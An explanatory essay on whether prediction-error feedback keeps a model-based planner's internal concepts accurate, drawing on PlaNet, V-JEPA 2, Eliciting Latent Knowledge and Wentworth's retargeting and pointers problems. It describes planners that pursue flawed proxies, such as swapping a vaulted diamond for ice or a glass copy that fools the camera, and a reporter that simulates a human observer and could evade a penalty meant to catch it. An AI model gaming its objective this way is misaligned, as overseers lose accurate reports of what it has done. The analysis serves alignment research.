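# Whether prediction-error feedback keeps a planner's internal concepts accurate in the states it seeks out

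## How a planner uses a learned world model, and what training scores

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what the system will observe, given what it has observed so far and what it does next. A planner is the part that searches over possible actions, using the world model to predict their results before the system acts.

A planner also needs an objective. Often the environment supplies a numerical reward, and the planner looks for actions that increase it. That works for a game score, but less well when the designer cares about something no sensor reports directly, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. A world model trained on enough footage of the vault may contain an internal quantity that represents the diamond, because the diamond helps explain what the cameras show. A designer could find that quantity and set the planner to keep it high. Researchers in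 AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about whether the quantity would still represent the diamond once a planner is working to raise it.

### One turn of the cycle

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes PlaNet, a system whose parts are unusually easy to tell apart. PlaNet learned to control simulated bodies, including a pole on a cart and a two-legged walker, from camera images and a reward signal.

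At the start of each turn, a network called an encoder uses the images and actions so far to infer a latent state, which is a list of numbers summarising the present situation. The images are the observations, the data the sensors deliver. The numbers in the latent state are latent variables, which the model uses to predict observations but never observes. PlaNet needs them because one image rarely shows everything. In the cart task, for example, the cart can slide out of the picture, and the system still has to keep track of it. A concept is a latent variable, or a pattern across several, that stands for something in the world, such as the position of the unseen cart.

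The planner then samples a batch of random action sequences. For each one, the world model predicts the latent state step by step, without generating images. Another network, the reward model, estimates the reward at each predicted state, and the planner adds up the estimates. It keeps the sequences with the highest totals, samples new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. The readout is the function that turns a latent state into the number the planner tries to raise. In PlaNet, the readout is the reward model.

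PlaNet carries out the first action of the chosen plan with a little random noise added, receives a new image, and plans again from scratch. When the episode ends, PlaNet adds its images, actions and rewards to the stored data. Training then adjusts the network's weights using sequences sampled at random from all the stored data, which began with a few episodes of random actions.

A new observation can therefore correct the system in two ways. During the episode, the system uses it to update its estimate of the current state. Later, training on it updates the model that produces those estimates. A system whose weights stay fixed after deployment gets only the first kind of correction.

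### What the prediction loss contains

Write o for the sequence of observations in a stretch of experience, a for the actions and s for the latent states. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observations that in fact arrived:

L = −ln p(o | a) = −ln ∫ p(o | s) p(s | a) ds

Here p(s | a) describes how latent states follow one another under the actions, and p(o | s) describes the images each state should produce. L is small when the model assigned high probability to the images the camera then recorded. The latent states appear only inside the integral, which averages over them, and no term compares s with the true state of the world.

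Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a neural network of this kind, so Hafner and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it:

L ≤ E[ −ln p(o | s) ] + KL( q(s | o, a) ‖ p(s | a) )

The encoder is q, and E averages over the states it infers. With PlaNet's simple image model, the first term reduces to the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the gap between the state the encoder infers after an image arrives and the state the model predicted beforehand. The model produces both distributions, so observations affect this term only through the encoder.

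The prediction loss L does not depend on the readout, f(s), so a designer can replace f with any other function of the latent state without changing L. PlaNet trains its readout, a reward model, with a separate loss of the same form, which compares predicted reward with the reward received. Dreamer 4, the agent presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), also trains the world model and the reward model at different times. Its developers first train the world model on videos and actions, then fine-tune a reward model and a policy (a network that chooses actions) into it. Both systems train the readout on rewards recorded in the data. A planner aimed at an internal concept has no such second source of feedback, and if an instrument reliably signaled "diamond present", the designer would hardly need the concept.

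Adding a training term that checks the concept directly would require a measurement of the variable it represents, which developers may not have. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of this obstacle. It defines a variable as observable, for an agent making a given decision, if the agent has immediate access to it, and as latent otherwise. A latent variable can become observable. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Variables can also be latent for the people who train a system. In the paper's running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences all of these, but neither the AI nor its developers have a measurement of it,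 so the training objective can depend only on the measurements that sunshine affects, not on sunshine directly. Better instruments would make some latent variables observable, though Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that every fact of interest will ever become so.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Many recent systems use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the encoder's representation of the next observation, called its embedding, rather than the image itself. Pixel prediction supplies rich feedback, as *QQWorld* (2026) notes, but it forces the model to account for visual detail that may be irrelevant to control, and repeated imagined rollouts then take a lot of compute.

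Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot footage with no rewards or task labels. The predictor's loss is the distance between its predicted embedding of the next frame and the encoder's embedding of the actual next frame. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the desired outcome and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to that embedding. It executes the first action, observes the result and replans. On robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, this method brought the gripper to within 4 cm of its target in three reaching tasks. Assran and colleagues capped each move at about 13 cm because larger moves were relatively unlike those in the training data.

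Such a system still checks its predictions against new observations, but only after the encoder has processed them. If the encoder discards the difference between the glint of a diamond and the glint of glass, that difference can never show up as prediction error. Discarding some detail is intentional, since Assran and colleagues want a model that ignores the exact position of each blade of grass. Their encoder also stays frozen while the predictor learns, so errors in predicting the effects of the robot's actions change the predictor but not the representation.

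An encoder that learns along with the predictor brings a different hazard. It can map every image to the same point, after which prediction is perfect and worthless. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent this by adding one term to the loss:

L = ‖predicted embedding − actual embedding‖² + λ · R

R grows as the embeddings depart from a bell-shaped spread that is equal in all directions, and λ sets its weight. R keeps the embeddings apart but does not determine what any direction in the embedding space should represent. For planning, the readout is again closeness to the embedding of a goal image. The training loss does not include this closeness, and the weights stay fixed during planning.

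Giving the goal as a picture also makes the planner depend on appearances, since two situations with the same embedding get the same score. Some designs use other signals to shape the representation. *LeWAM* (2026), for instance, trains one network to predict both the next latent state and the actions in recorded behaviour, so the actions influence what information the latent state keeps. Training then scores action predictions as well as state predictions, but still on recorded data.

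### Aiming a search at an internal concept

The gap between what training scores and what a planner pursues matters most for the alignment researcher John Wentworth's proposal to "just retarget the search", made in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He thought that if interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, became good enough, engineers could skip elaborate training schemes and set a system's goal by hand. They would find the internal concept that matches what they want the system to pursue, find the internal process that searches for ways to reach goals, and rewire that process to target the concept.

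The proposal assumes that the system forms an internal concept of the intended target. Wentworth expects this based on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners would form much the same concepts. The proposal also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the system that will work towards whatever goal it receives.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted the second assumption in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah argued that search takes more computation than rules of thumb, so a network with a limited budget may weigh only a handful of plans, leaving most of the work of finding a good plan to whatever proposed them. Wentworth answered that a search can make its own rules of thumb. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze makes the straight-line distance to the exit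 a usable guide, for any exit. He added that people take on quite arbitrary tasks at work and find ways to do them. The dispute hardly arises for a system like PlaNet, because its engineers wrote the search themselves and can direct it at any readout they like, so the first assumption matters more there.

Wentworth also listed weaknesses. The system may not have a ready-made concept for the target, so the target would probably have to be composed in the system's internal language of concepts. He thought "user intention" was more likely to be expressible in that language than "human values". He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also wanted the system to handle ontology shifts (changes in the basic concepts it uses to describe the world) well, because otherwise the target might lose its meaning. In *The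 Plan* (2025), his end-of-year update, retargeting is still the intended last step and natural abstraction is still the main bottleneck.

*The Plan* (2023) argues that the concept does not have to be perfectly accurate. If the readout differs from what the designer wants by at most a small amount ε in every state, the plan that scores highest can be at most 2ε worse than the best plan, because the readout may overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best one by ε. But if the readout is close to right almost everywhere and badly wrong in some region, a search for high scores may end up in that region. A training loss measures average error over past experience, so a low loss does not guarantee that the error is small in every state.

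### Wrong predictions and wrong concepts

Two different faults can make a planner choose bad actions. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI operates the locks and machinery of the SmartVault, a vault that holds a diamond. Its world model uses the camera feed and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. The planner looks for actions whose predicted footage people would judge good, with the diamond safe on its pedestal.

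Suppose the model predicts footage of the diamond in place, but after the planner acts, the camera shows an empty pedestal. The loss rises because the prediction was wrong, and training has an error to correct. When a planner picks plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them in this way, engineers call it model exploitation.

Now suppose that the actions lead to someone swapping the diamond for a fake. The model predicts footage of a gleaming stone on the pedestal, and the camera footage matches, perhaps to the pixel. If the quantity that the planner was raising still indicates "diamond present", the concept actually represents something like "looks like a diamond on camera", which had coincided with real diamonds until then. The prediction loss doesn't reveal this error, because the model predicted the footage correctly.

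This second fault can arise in two ways. The latent state may not distinguish the diamond from the fake at all, or it may contain the distinction in a part that the readout doesn't use. Christiano and colleagues are mostly concerned with the latter case. They argue that a model that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering in some form. The outcome for the planner is the same in both cases, but a better readout can help only if the latent state contains the distinction.

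People disagree about whether training on prediction error keeps a planner's concepts representing the right things in the states the planner seeks out. Some argue that it does, and that it works best in those states, because the planner's own actions keep producing new observations from them. Opponents reply that training scores only predicted observations, so a concept can come to represent the wrong thing without increasing prediction error, however much data the planner collects. Of those who give conditional answers, some hold that a useful concept contributes to so many predictions that an error in it will show up in one of them, and others that observations identify the true variables only when the world and the data meet particular conditions. People also disagree about whether searching for high-scoring plans tends to select those on which the planner's concept fails, and about whether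 corrective data would arrive before the damage was done.

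## The case that prediction error corrects concepts

The argument that prediction error keeps concepts accurate starts from a contrast between beliefs and goals. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI, published a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Item 21 states the premise: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." He reasons that a question such as what the environment is like has close to a single answer. A system that gets the answer wrong predicts badly, which raises its loss, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, pushes it back towards the right one. The same process also corrects a faulty way of forming beliefs.

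Yudkowsky argues that nothing corrects goals the way prediction error corrects concepts. Many different goals are internally consistent, and a goal can match the training objective in every tested case yet differ from it elsewhere without being corrected. In his example, natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet it produced human minds that could reach the Moon and that cared only loosely about having descendants. He therefore expects the capabilities of AI systems to carry over to new situations further than their alignment does.

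A concept that a planner pursues falls on both sides of this contrast, since it is part of the world model and also the planner's target. The extended argument treats it as a belief. Designers choose "diamond" as the target, and that choice needs no correction from the world. But the latent variable for "diamond" can be wrong, for example if it is high when no diamond is there, and prediction error should correct it as it corrects the rest of the model. A goal written in the model's concepts would then improve as the concepts did.

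Yudkowsky does not draw this conclusion. In item 19, he writes that nobody knows how to use losses and sensory inputs to aim a system at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its sense data and reward. The extended argument is a reconstruction that combines his premise with formal results about learned models, most of which come from work on other questions.

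### From a wrong concept to a corrected plan

Suppose the SmartVault's latent variable for the diamond actually tracks sparkle. This mistake caused no prediction errors in training, because nothing else on the pedestal had ever sparkled. The planner looks for actions that will make the variable high and finds that a heap of crushed ice scores higher than the diamond, so it replaces the diamond on the pedestal with ice.

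The model has also learned that diamonds stay where they are, so when the variable is high, it predicts footage of a glittering pedestal until morning. A few hours later, the camera shows a puddle. The loss on that footage is large, and training changes the weights behind the forecast. The most direct repair is for the variable to stop responding to ice. In the next search, the ice plan scores poorly and the planner chooses a different one. If that plan rests on a different mistake, carrying it out produces data about that mistake too.

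On this account, the planner's search, unlike a fixed data set, picks out states where the concept is too optimistic, and each visit to such a state supplies training data about it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, warn that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. A defender of the argument can accept this warning, because if the system keeps training, repeated visits add that transition to the data until it makes up a good part of the average. Errors in places the planner never goes would remain, but they would not affect what it does.

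That last point holds only for errors that make a state look better than it is. If the model wrongly predicts that a good plan will lose the diamond, the planner never tries the plan, so it never observes anything that would correct the prediction. The formal results below therefore require some data from outside the planner's feedback loop.

The repair of the concept is the step most open to dispute, because training only has to fix the forecast. It could do so by adding a separate variable for ice while the "diamond" variable still tracks sparkle.

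### What a small model error can cost

The first formal support concerns the value of a policy, which is the expected total discounted reward from following it. Each step's reward counts g times as much as the one before, where the discount g is between 0 and 1. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a policy's value is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1−g).

The model's error at a given state and action is the total-variation distance between its predicted distribution over next states and the true one. This is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Let e be the average of that error over the states and actions that the policy meets in the real world, with later steps counting for less. Then

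|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ g·e / (1−g)²

The bound comes from adding up the error in value from each step. On average, the model puts a share e of its probability on the wrong next state. Two states can differ in value by at most 1/(1−g), and that difference is discounted by g because it comes one step later, so each step adds at most g·e/(1−g). Summing the discounted errors over all steps multiplies this by another 1/(1−g).

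With g = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.9, out of a maximum value of 10. If a model misplaces 1% of its probability along the policy's path, its estimate of the policy's value is therefore off by at most 9% of the maximum.

The defender's case depends on e being an average over the states the policy visits, so the model needs to be accurate only in those states. Running the policy in the world samples them, so retraining on the resulting data reduces the error in the bound.

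Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the result to Kearns and Singh (2002), whose earlier version is stricter because it requires the error to be small in every state. Lobel and Parr found the smallest bound that holds in general under that condition. With the same numbers, it is about 0.83, close to what the simpler formula gives. They also give an example that reaches this bound. In the real environment, an agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, for a total discounted value of 10. The model wrongly includes a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit, which lowers the predicted value to about 9.17.

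The guarantee weakens quickly as the planner looks further ahead. If g rises to 0.99 and e stays at 0.01, the simple formula gives a bound of 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing, and Lobel and Parr's formula gives about 50. Small errors compound over a long plan, so a planner with distant goals needs a much more accurate model than one with near goals.

A planner also has to choose between policies, and it picks the one that looks best in its model. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss, compared with the policy that is actually best, is at most the model's error about the chosen policy plus its error about the best one. Running the chosen policy supplies data about the first error. The second error, a formal version of the false-fear problem, concerns states the planner may never visit.

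### Retraining on the planner's own data

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the informal loop into an algorithm with a performance guarantee. They first analysed a simpler method, in which engineers collect data once, fit a model, plan with it and deploy the resulting policy. The guarantee for this method includes a mismatch factor, which is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given state and how often that state and action occur together in the data. If the policy takes an action in a state where the data has no example of it, the ratio is infinite and the method guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell thought this likely in practice, because a model fitted to few examples from a region may predict much better results there than the policy would actually get, which leads the planner to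 choose that region.

Their remedy is data aggregation. In each round, the system draws half its new data from running its current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as expert demonstrations. It adds both to everything gathered before, updates the model and plans again with the new model.

Ross and Bagnell write their results in costs, which the planner tries to keep low. After N rounds, the best policy found so far satisfies, for any rival policy,

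its cost ≤ rival's cost + planning error + c·H·(m + regret)

Here m is the prediction error of the best model the learner could have chosen, averaged over all the pooled data. This error is twice the total-variation distance used above. Regret is how much worse the learner's successive models did than a single well-chosen model would have. With a suitable learning method, it shrinks towards zero over the rounds. H is g/(1−g)² times the range of possible costs, the same multiplier as in the value bound. The factor c measures how well the exploration data cover the rival policy. The bound no longer has a mismatch factor for the system's own policy, because the system now trains on the states that policy reaches.

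Suppose that costs run from 0 to 1, g is 0.9, planning is perfect, regret has become negligible, and the best available model misplaces 1% of its probability, so m is 0.02. If the exploration data match the rival policy exactly, then c = 1 and the system is guaranteed to be within 1.8 of the rival. This is twice the earlier 0.9 because the model's error counts once for each of the two policies compared. If the rival spends its time in situations that are five times rarer in the exploration data, c can be 5, and the guarantee allows a gap of 9 out of a possible 10.

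The guarantee therefore needs exploration data that cover some good policy, a planner that finds nearly the best plan in each model, and a learning method whose regret vanishes. At least one model the learner can represent must also predict the pooled data well, but none has to be perfect, and dropping that requirement was the main advance over earlier work. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence or to a random mixture of them all. It does not extend to the last policy, although in Ross and Bagnell's trials on a simulated helicopter the last one often did as well.

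The theorem is most useful to the case about concepts because it implies that failure can be detected. If regret has become negligible, planning is good and exploration is adequate, then either the system finds a good policy or no available model predicts the pooled data well. In the second case, prediction error stays high, so engineers can see the problem and try a better class of models. By contrast, when data is collected only once, a model can predict its training data very well and still produce a bad policy.

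When every available model has some flaw, the one with the lowest average error is not always the best for planning. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song et al., 2023) describes a small world with one important fork, where the wrong turn leads to a heavily penalized state. The learner must choose between a model that is right only about the fork and a model that is wrong only about the fork. Ordinary training selects the second because its prediction error is lower, but only the first lets the planner take the correct turn. Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds here, but m is so large that the theorem guarantees little. The few moments when a diamond in a vault might be lost are forks of this kind.

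More recent work strengthens the loop by searching for errors deliberately. Dann and colleagues treat learning as a contest in which an adversary picks policies and the learner must supply a model that values them correctly. They prove that with a learning method whose regret vanishes, the average gap between modelled and real value falls to a limit set by how well the best available model predicts the states that the adversary's policies visit. They also show that, under a smoothness condition on values, the worst gap any policy can produce is at most a constant times the reward available in a related problem, where an agent earns reward for reaching states in which the model's next-step predictions are bad. Engineers can train such an agent with standard methods and use what it finds to correct the model. This partly answers the worry about false fears, because the error-seeking agent visits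 states whether or not the planner rates them highly.

### What competent agents must have learned

A third result goes in the opposite direction and derives accuracy from success. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, regardless of its design or training. If so, a planner that keeps succeeding at varied, long tasks cannot be badly mistaken about how its world behaves.

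Their environments have a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other, and the agent sees the current state in full. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then taking an action that leads to another, or a choice between several sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, which means that for every such goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can only put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate p̂ with

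|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

If p = 0.5, an agent that achieves goals of 101 subgoals half as often as the best possible agent gives an estimate of p within 0.1 of the true value. With goals of about 10,000 subgoals, the estimate would be within 0.01.

The proof works by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The agent first moves left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times, and then has to press the button 100 times. A competent agent picks the likelier side. As k goes up, its choice switches from right to left somewhere near the true frequency, so a switch at around 30 shows that the door opens about 30% of the time.

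The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals settled by its next state without having learned any transition probabilities, because its choices carry no information about them. In an experiment, they trained agents on random experience in a world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the length n of the goals the agents had mastered increased.

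When p is close to zero, the error the theorem permits can be many times larger than p, so a capable agent might not know about a transition that happens once in ten thousand tries. The theorem shows only that an accurate model is implicit in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with that model, let alone that a variable labelled "diamond" corresponds to anything in it.

The assumption that the agent sees the whole state is a larger gap for this question, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it saw only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that receive only observations and may act at random, if their failure rate is below one half. The extension helps the defender less than it appears to, because its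 goals still refer to the real underlying states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal and know nothing about the underlying world, for example if every state looked the same. The proof also relies on goals with no time limit, for which moving at random is good enough, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

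So an agent's competence is evidence that it accurately models whatever its goals are about. An agent that reliably gets diamonds into vaults, with success judged by where the diamonds are, must know a good deal about diamonds. We can't infer this about an agent that reliably produces footage of diamonds in vaults.

### The reward that the guarantees take as given

The value bound and Ross and Bagnell's guarantee both assume that the planner reads the reward correctly from the state. Ross and Bagnell explicitly take the cost function to be known. So do Dann and colleagues in their main analysis, and Vemula and colleagues, who add that their results can be extended. The assumption is reasonable in much of engineering. The cost of a helicopter manoeuvre, for example, can be a fixed function of the helicopter's position and controls, so that only the physics needs to be learned.

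Without that assumption, the bound acquires a second term. Let d be the average gap between the reward that the planner's readout reports and the true reward, over the states and actions that the policy meets. Dann and colleagues' extended version then gives

|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ ( d + g·e/(1−g) ) / (1−g)

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for worlds without randomness that splits in the same way, into a term for reward error and a term for dynamics error. The two terms add, so reducing one does not reduce the other. Suppose the model predicts perfectly, with e = 0, but the readout assigns a reward of 1 at every step to a fake diamond worth 0. Then d = 1, and with g = 0.9 the error is 10, which is the full scale.

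Data aggregation can reduce d as well as e when the new data include the true rewards. Dann and colleagues' extended method needs those rewards because it compares them with predicted ones. They say that when a reward is meant to express what people want, the error is unknown and human feedback has to supply it. A planner aimed at "diamond" gets no such feedback, so its new footage can reduce e, but neither guarantee limits d.

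## The reply that only observations are scored

When the ice on the pedestal melted, the puddle caused a prediction error that training could correct. Critics of the argument from prediction error point out that many mistakes cause no such error, because the observations still match the predictions.

### A diamond and a glass copy

For example, a system might have a camera that detects only whether something in a box sparkles. Diamonds and cut glass sparkle equally well. The training data contain empty boxes and boxes with real diamonds, but none with glass copies. The world model has learned from other footage how people cut glass and how cut glass reflects light.

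The designer wants a readout for "diamond" and looks in the latent state for a quantity that is high for boxes with diamonds and low for empty ones. Two quantities fit, one that is high when the box holds a diamond and one that is high when it holds anything that sparkles. The prediction loss doesn't depend on the readout, so it is the same whichever one the designer picks. Labelling every box by hand wouldn't help, because both quantities match every label.

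The planner can now mine a diamond, which works half the time, or make a glass copy, which works 99 times in 100. The world model predicts both success rates correctly, so the choice depends only on the readout:

| Readout | Score for mining | Score for the glass copy | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "diamond" | 0.5 | 0 | mine a diamond |
| "sparkle" | 0.5 | 0.99 | make a glass copy |

Suppose the designer picked "sparkle". The planner makes the copy, and the camera records the sparkle, which the model predicted with probability 0.99. The loss on that observation is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The copy fails once in a hundred tries, leaving the box dark, and the loss is then −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. The average loss is about 0.06 nats, the lowest any model could achieve on an event that happens 99% of the time. Because the predicted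 probability is right, the small adjustments to the model after successes and the large ones after failures cancel out on average.

Mining would have produced a higher loss. A planner that predicts a 0.5 chance of finding a diamond has a loss of about 0.69 whether or not it finds one, so the planner with the wrong concept ends up with the lower prediction error. The loss depends on how predictable the outcome was, regardless of what the designer thinks of it.

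Retraining on the planner's own data doesn't correct the "sparkle" readout. After a thousand rounds, the data contain about 990 glass copies, and the model predicts them as well as ever. The readout has mistaken each copy for a diamond, but training doesn't measure those errors. Someone could open the boxes and check, or a second sensor could tell glass from diamond, but then the correction would come from a new measurement.

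The example favors the critics in one way, because it assumes a model that already predicts glass well. With a worse model, the first few copies would raise the loss. Training would then improve the forecasts of sparkle, possibly without changing what the readout measures.

### Relabelling the latent state

The two readouts in the example happen to agree on the training data. A more general argument shows that prediction loss doesn't determine what any particular internal variable measures.

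Let f be the encoder, which turns a history h of observations and actions into a latent state z. Let F be the dynamics, which turn a latent state and an action into the next latent state, and let O be the decoder, which turns a latent state into a predicted observation. Choose any invertible map A on latent states, meaning one that a second map, A⁻¹, exactly undoes. Then build a new model:

f′(h) = A f(h)

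F′(z, a) = A F(A⁻¹z, a)

O′(z) = O(A⁻¹z)

At every step, the new model's latent state is A applied to the old model's, and the new decoder undoes A before predicting. Both models predict the same observations after every history and for every plan, so they have the same prediction error on any data, including data that a planner gathers later.

*Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026) proves this for a model that also predicts rewards and values. If those outputs are adjusted in the same way, every action sequence keeps its score and the planner chooses the same plans. The scores and plans can change if the latent state changes but the readout doesn't.

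Suppose the latent state is a pair of numbers (d, g), where d is 1 if the box holds a diamond and g is 1 if it holds glass. The decoder predicts sparkle when d + g is 1. We can relabel the pair as (d + g, g) without losing information, because subtracting the second number from the first gives back d. The new decoder predicts sparkle when the first number is 1. No observation could distinguish the two models, but a readout fixed on the first number measures diamonds in the original model and sparkle in the relabelled one.

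A designer who knows about glass and fits the readout after training can avoid this mistake by subtracting. But the case for correction depends on continued training, and each update could shift the latent state slightly while the readout stays fixed. Such shifts wouldn't increase prediction error, though this argument doesn't show that gradient descent would make them.

Relabelling can also change the choices of a planner that scores states by their distance from a goal state. Suppose one outcome lies 1 unit from the goal along the first axis, and another lies 1.5 units away along the second. If a relabelling doubles the first axis, the first outcome is now 2 units away and the second is closer. Losses that measure distances between embeddings, like LeWorldModel's, rule out such stretches but not rotations. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows that, under added assumptions,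 a related method recovers the true variables up to a linear map.

A linear map can still mix things that a planner needs to keep apart. *DSReg* (2026) gives the example of a household robot asked to slide a cup left and leave a nearby knife alone. If one learned variable blends the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. The latent state contains both positions in full, but no single variable represents either one alone.

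In *Olaf-World*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found signs of free relabelling in video models that infer actions, such as "move forward", from successive frames. Training never compares the inferred actions across clips, so the same action can have a different code in each setting without raising the loss. They trained a simple classifier to recognise eight actions from the codes in first-person footage, then applied it unchanged to third-person footage. For an earlier system, AdaWorld, the classifier's score fell from 0.60 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on third-person footage did about equally poorly on third-person and first-person footage, scoring 0.48 and 0.50.

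To fix this, they added a training term that ties the codes to changes in the features of a separate, frozen video encoder. The first pair of scores rose to 0.81 and 0.63. Part of the remaining gap may reflect how different the two kinds of footage look. The improvement came from giving all the clips a common reference, which frame prediction alone had not supplied.

Relabelling keeps all the information in the latent state, unlike an encoder that discards the difference between diamond and glass. A second prediction task can penalise an encoder for discarding such information. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) considers two actions, a₁ and a₂, with different physical results that the encoder maps to the same embedding. Predictions of the embedding can still have zero error, but a network that predicts the action from the embedding will make errors. If a₁ occurs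 with probability p and a₂ otherwise, the network's best prediction is the average p·a₁ + (1−p)·a₂, with a mean squared error of p(1−p)‖a₁ − a₂‖². Training on this second error would push the encoder to represent mining and glass-cutting differently, but it wouldn't determine which of them the readout should favour.

### Training the readout on human answers

A designer could try to settle what the readout measures by training it on questions that people can answer. Christiano and colleagues examined this approach for the SmartVault. They add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor and train the reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The training questions cover only scenes simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

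The designer hopes to train a reporter that is a direct translator, which finds the answer in the predictor's latent state and puts it in human terms. Training could instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give the same answers and have the same loss wherever people judge correctly. Their answers differ when the footage would fool a person, which is when the designer wanted a reporter. If some of the training labels are mistaken, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes.

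Better data would help up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick a second person and then label what really happened. This would add correctly labelled cases like the glass copies to the training set. But a reporter could still pass by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would then fail on a trick that depends on physics no human knows.

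Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to penalise the human simulator directly, and one of these uses relabelling. A direct translator depends on details of the predictor, such as whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, so rearranging the variables makes its answers gibberish. A human simulator needs only the predicted video and keeps working. Training could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. But a bad reporter could evade the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and answering nonsensically whenever it finds a different one. This takes little extra machinery if the predictor is simple to describe.

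"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a training strategy after finding one plausible case in which it fails. Its counterexamples therefore show that training could produce the wrong reporter, but not how often it would.

### Why the goal has to be a latent variable

In item 19 of the list that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that defining the goal in terms of observations wouldn't make it safer, even though training checks observations. He writes that nobody knows a function of a webcam's image that guarantees the safety of people outside the frame whenever the image looks right. He calls this a fact about the world rather than about any particular AI, because for any image there are possible disasters that would produce it. A function of the image must give such a disaster the same score as a safe situation that produces the same image.

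A latent state can be more informative than the image because the system also infers it from its own actions. A system that has just cut a piece of glass has a record of doing so, even if the result looks like a diamond on camera. This is a good reason to aim a planner at a latent variable, but if a thief swapped the stone before the system was switched on and left no trace, the system couldn't detect the swap from its observations or actions.

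Wentworth reached a similar conclusion starting from human values. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he describes people as having world models that contain trees, cars and other people, none of which appear as such in raw sensory data. People's values depend mostly on these latent variables. Someone may want a stranger to be happy without ever finding out whether the stranger is, and an apparent smile would not satisfy that wish if it were really a grimace.

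He gives an example of what goes wrong when an AI learns from appearances instead. The AI asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People give low ranks to worlds whose news pictures show mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the news doesn't cover. The AI may conclude that people prefer worlds where atrocities go unreported. It has learned what makes a world look good to people, which differs from what makes it good by their own standards.

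Aiming at the latent variable itself requires knowing what it refers to. Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another model of the world, correspond to a given latent variable, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to it. For example, a person can value the happiness of ghosts, but an AI trying to help can't make ghosts happy because they don't exist. If the AI uses the person's world model, it inherits that model's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

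Testing a model's accuracy can't settle such questions, because accuracy normally means accuracy about sense data. But one of Wentworth's points supports the defenders of prediction error. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, so examining one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that pattern. So some latent variables, unlike ghosts, are connected to the world in a way that affects predictions.

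### A perfect simulation of a forest

Better predictions alone would not solve the pointers problem, as Wentworth had argued in *Alignment By Default*, also from 2020. A model that simulated every molecule in a forest could predict anything an observer there could see. It would contain the trees as arrangements of molecules, but it would have no variable for which molecules make up a tree. To make a planner preserve trees, someone would have to supply a function from molecules to trees, and the model would predict just as well if that function were wrong.

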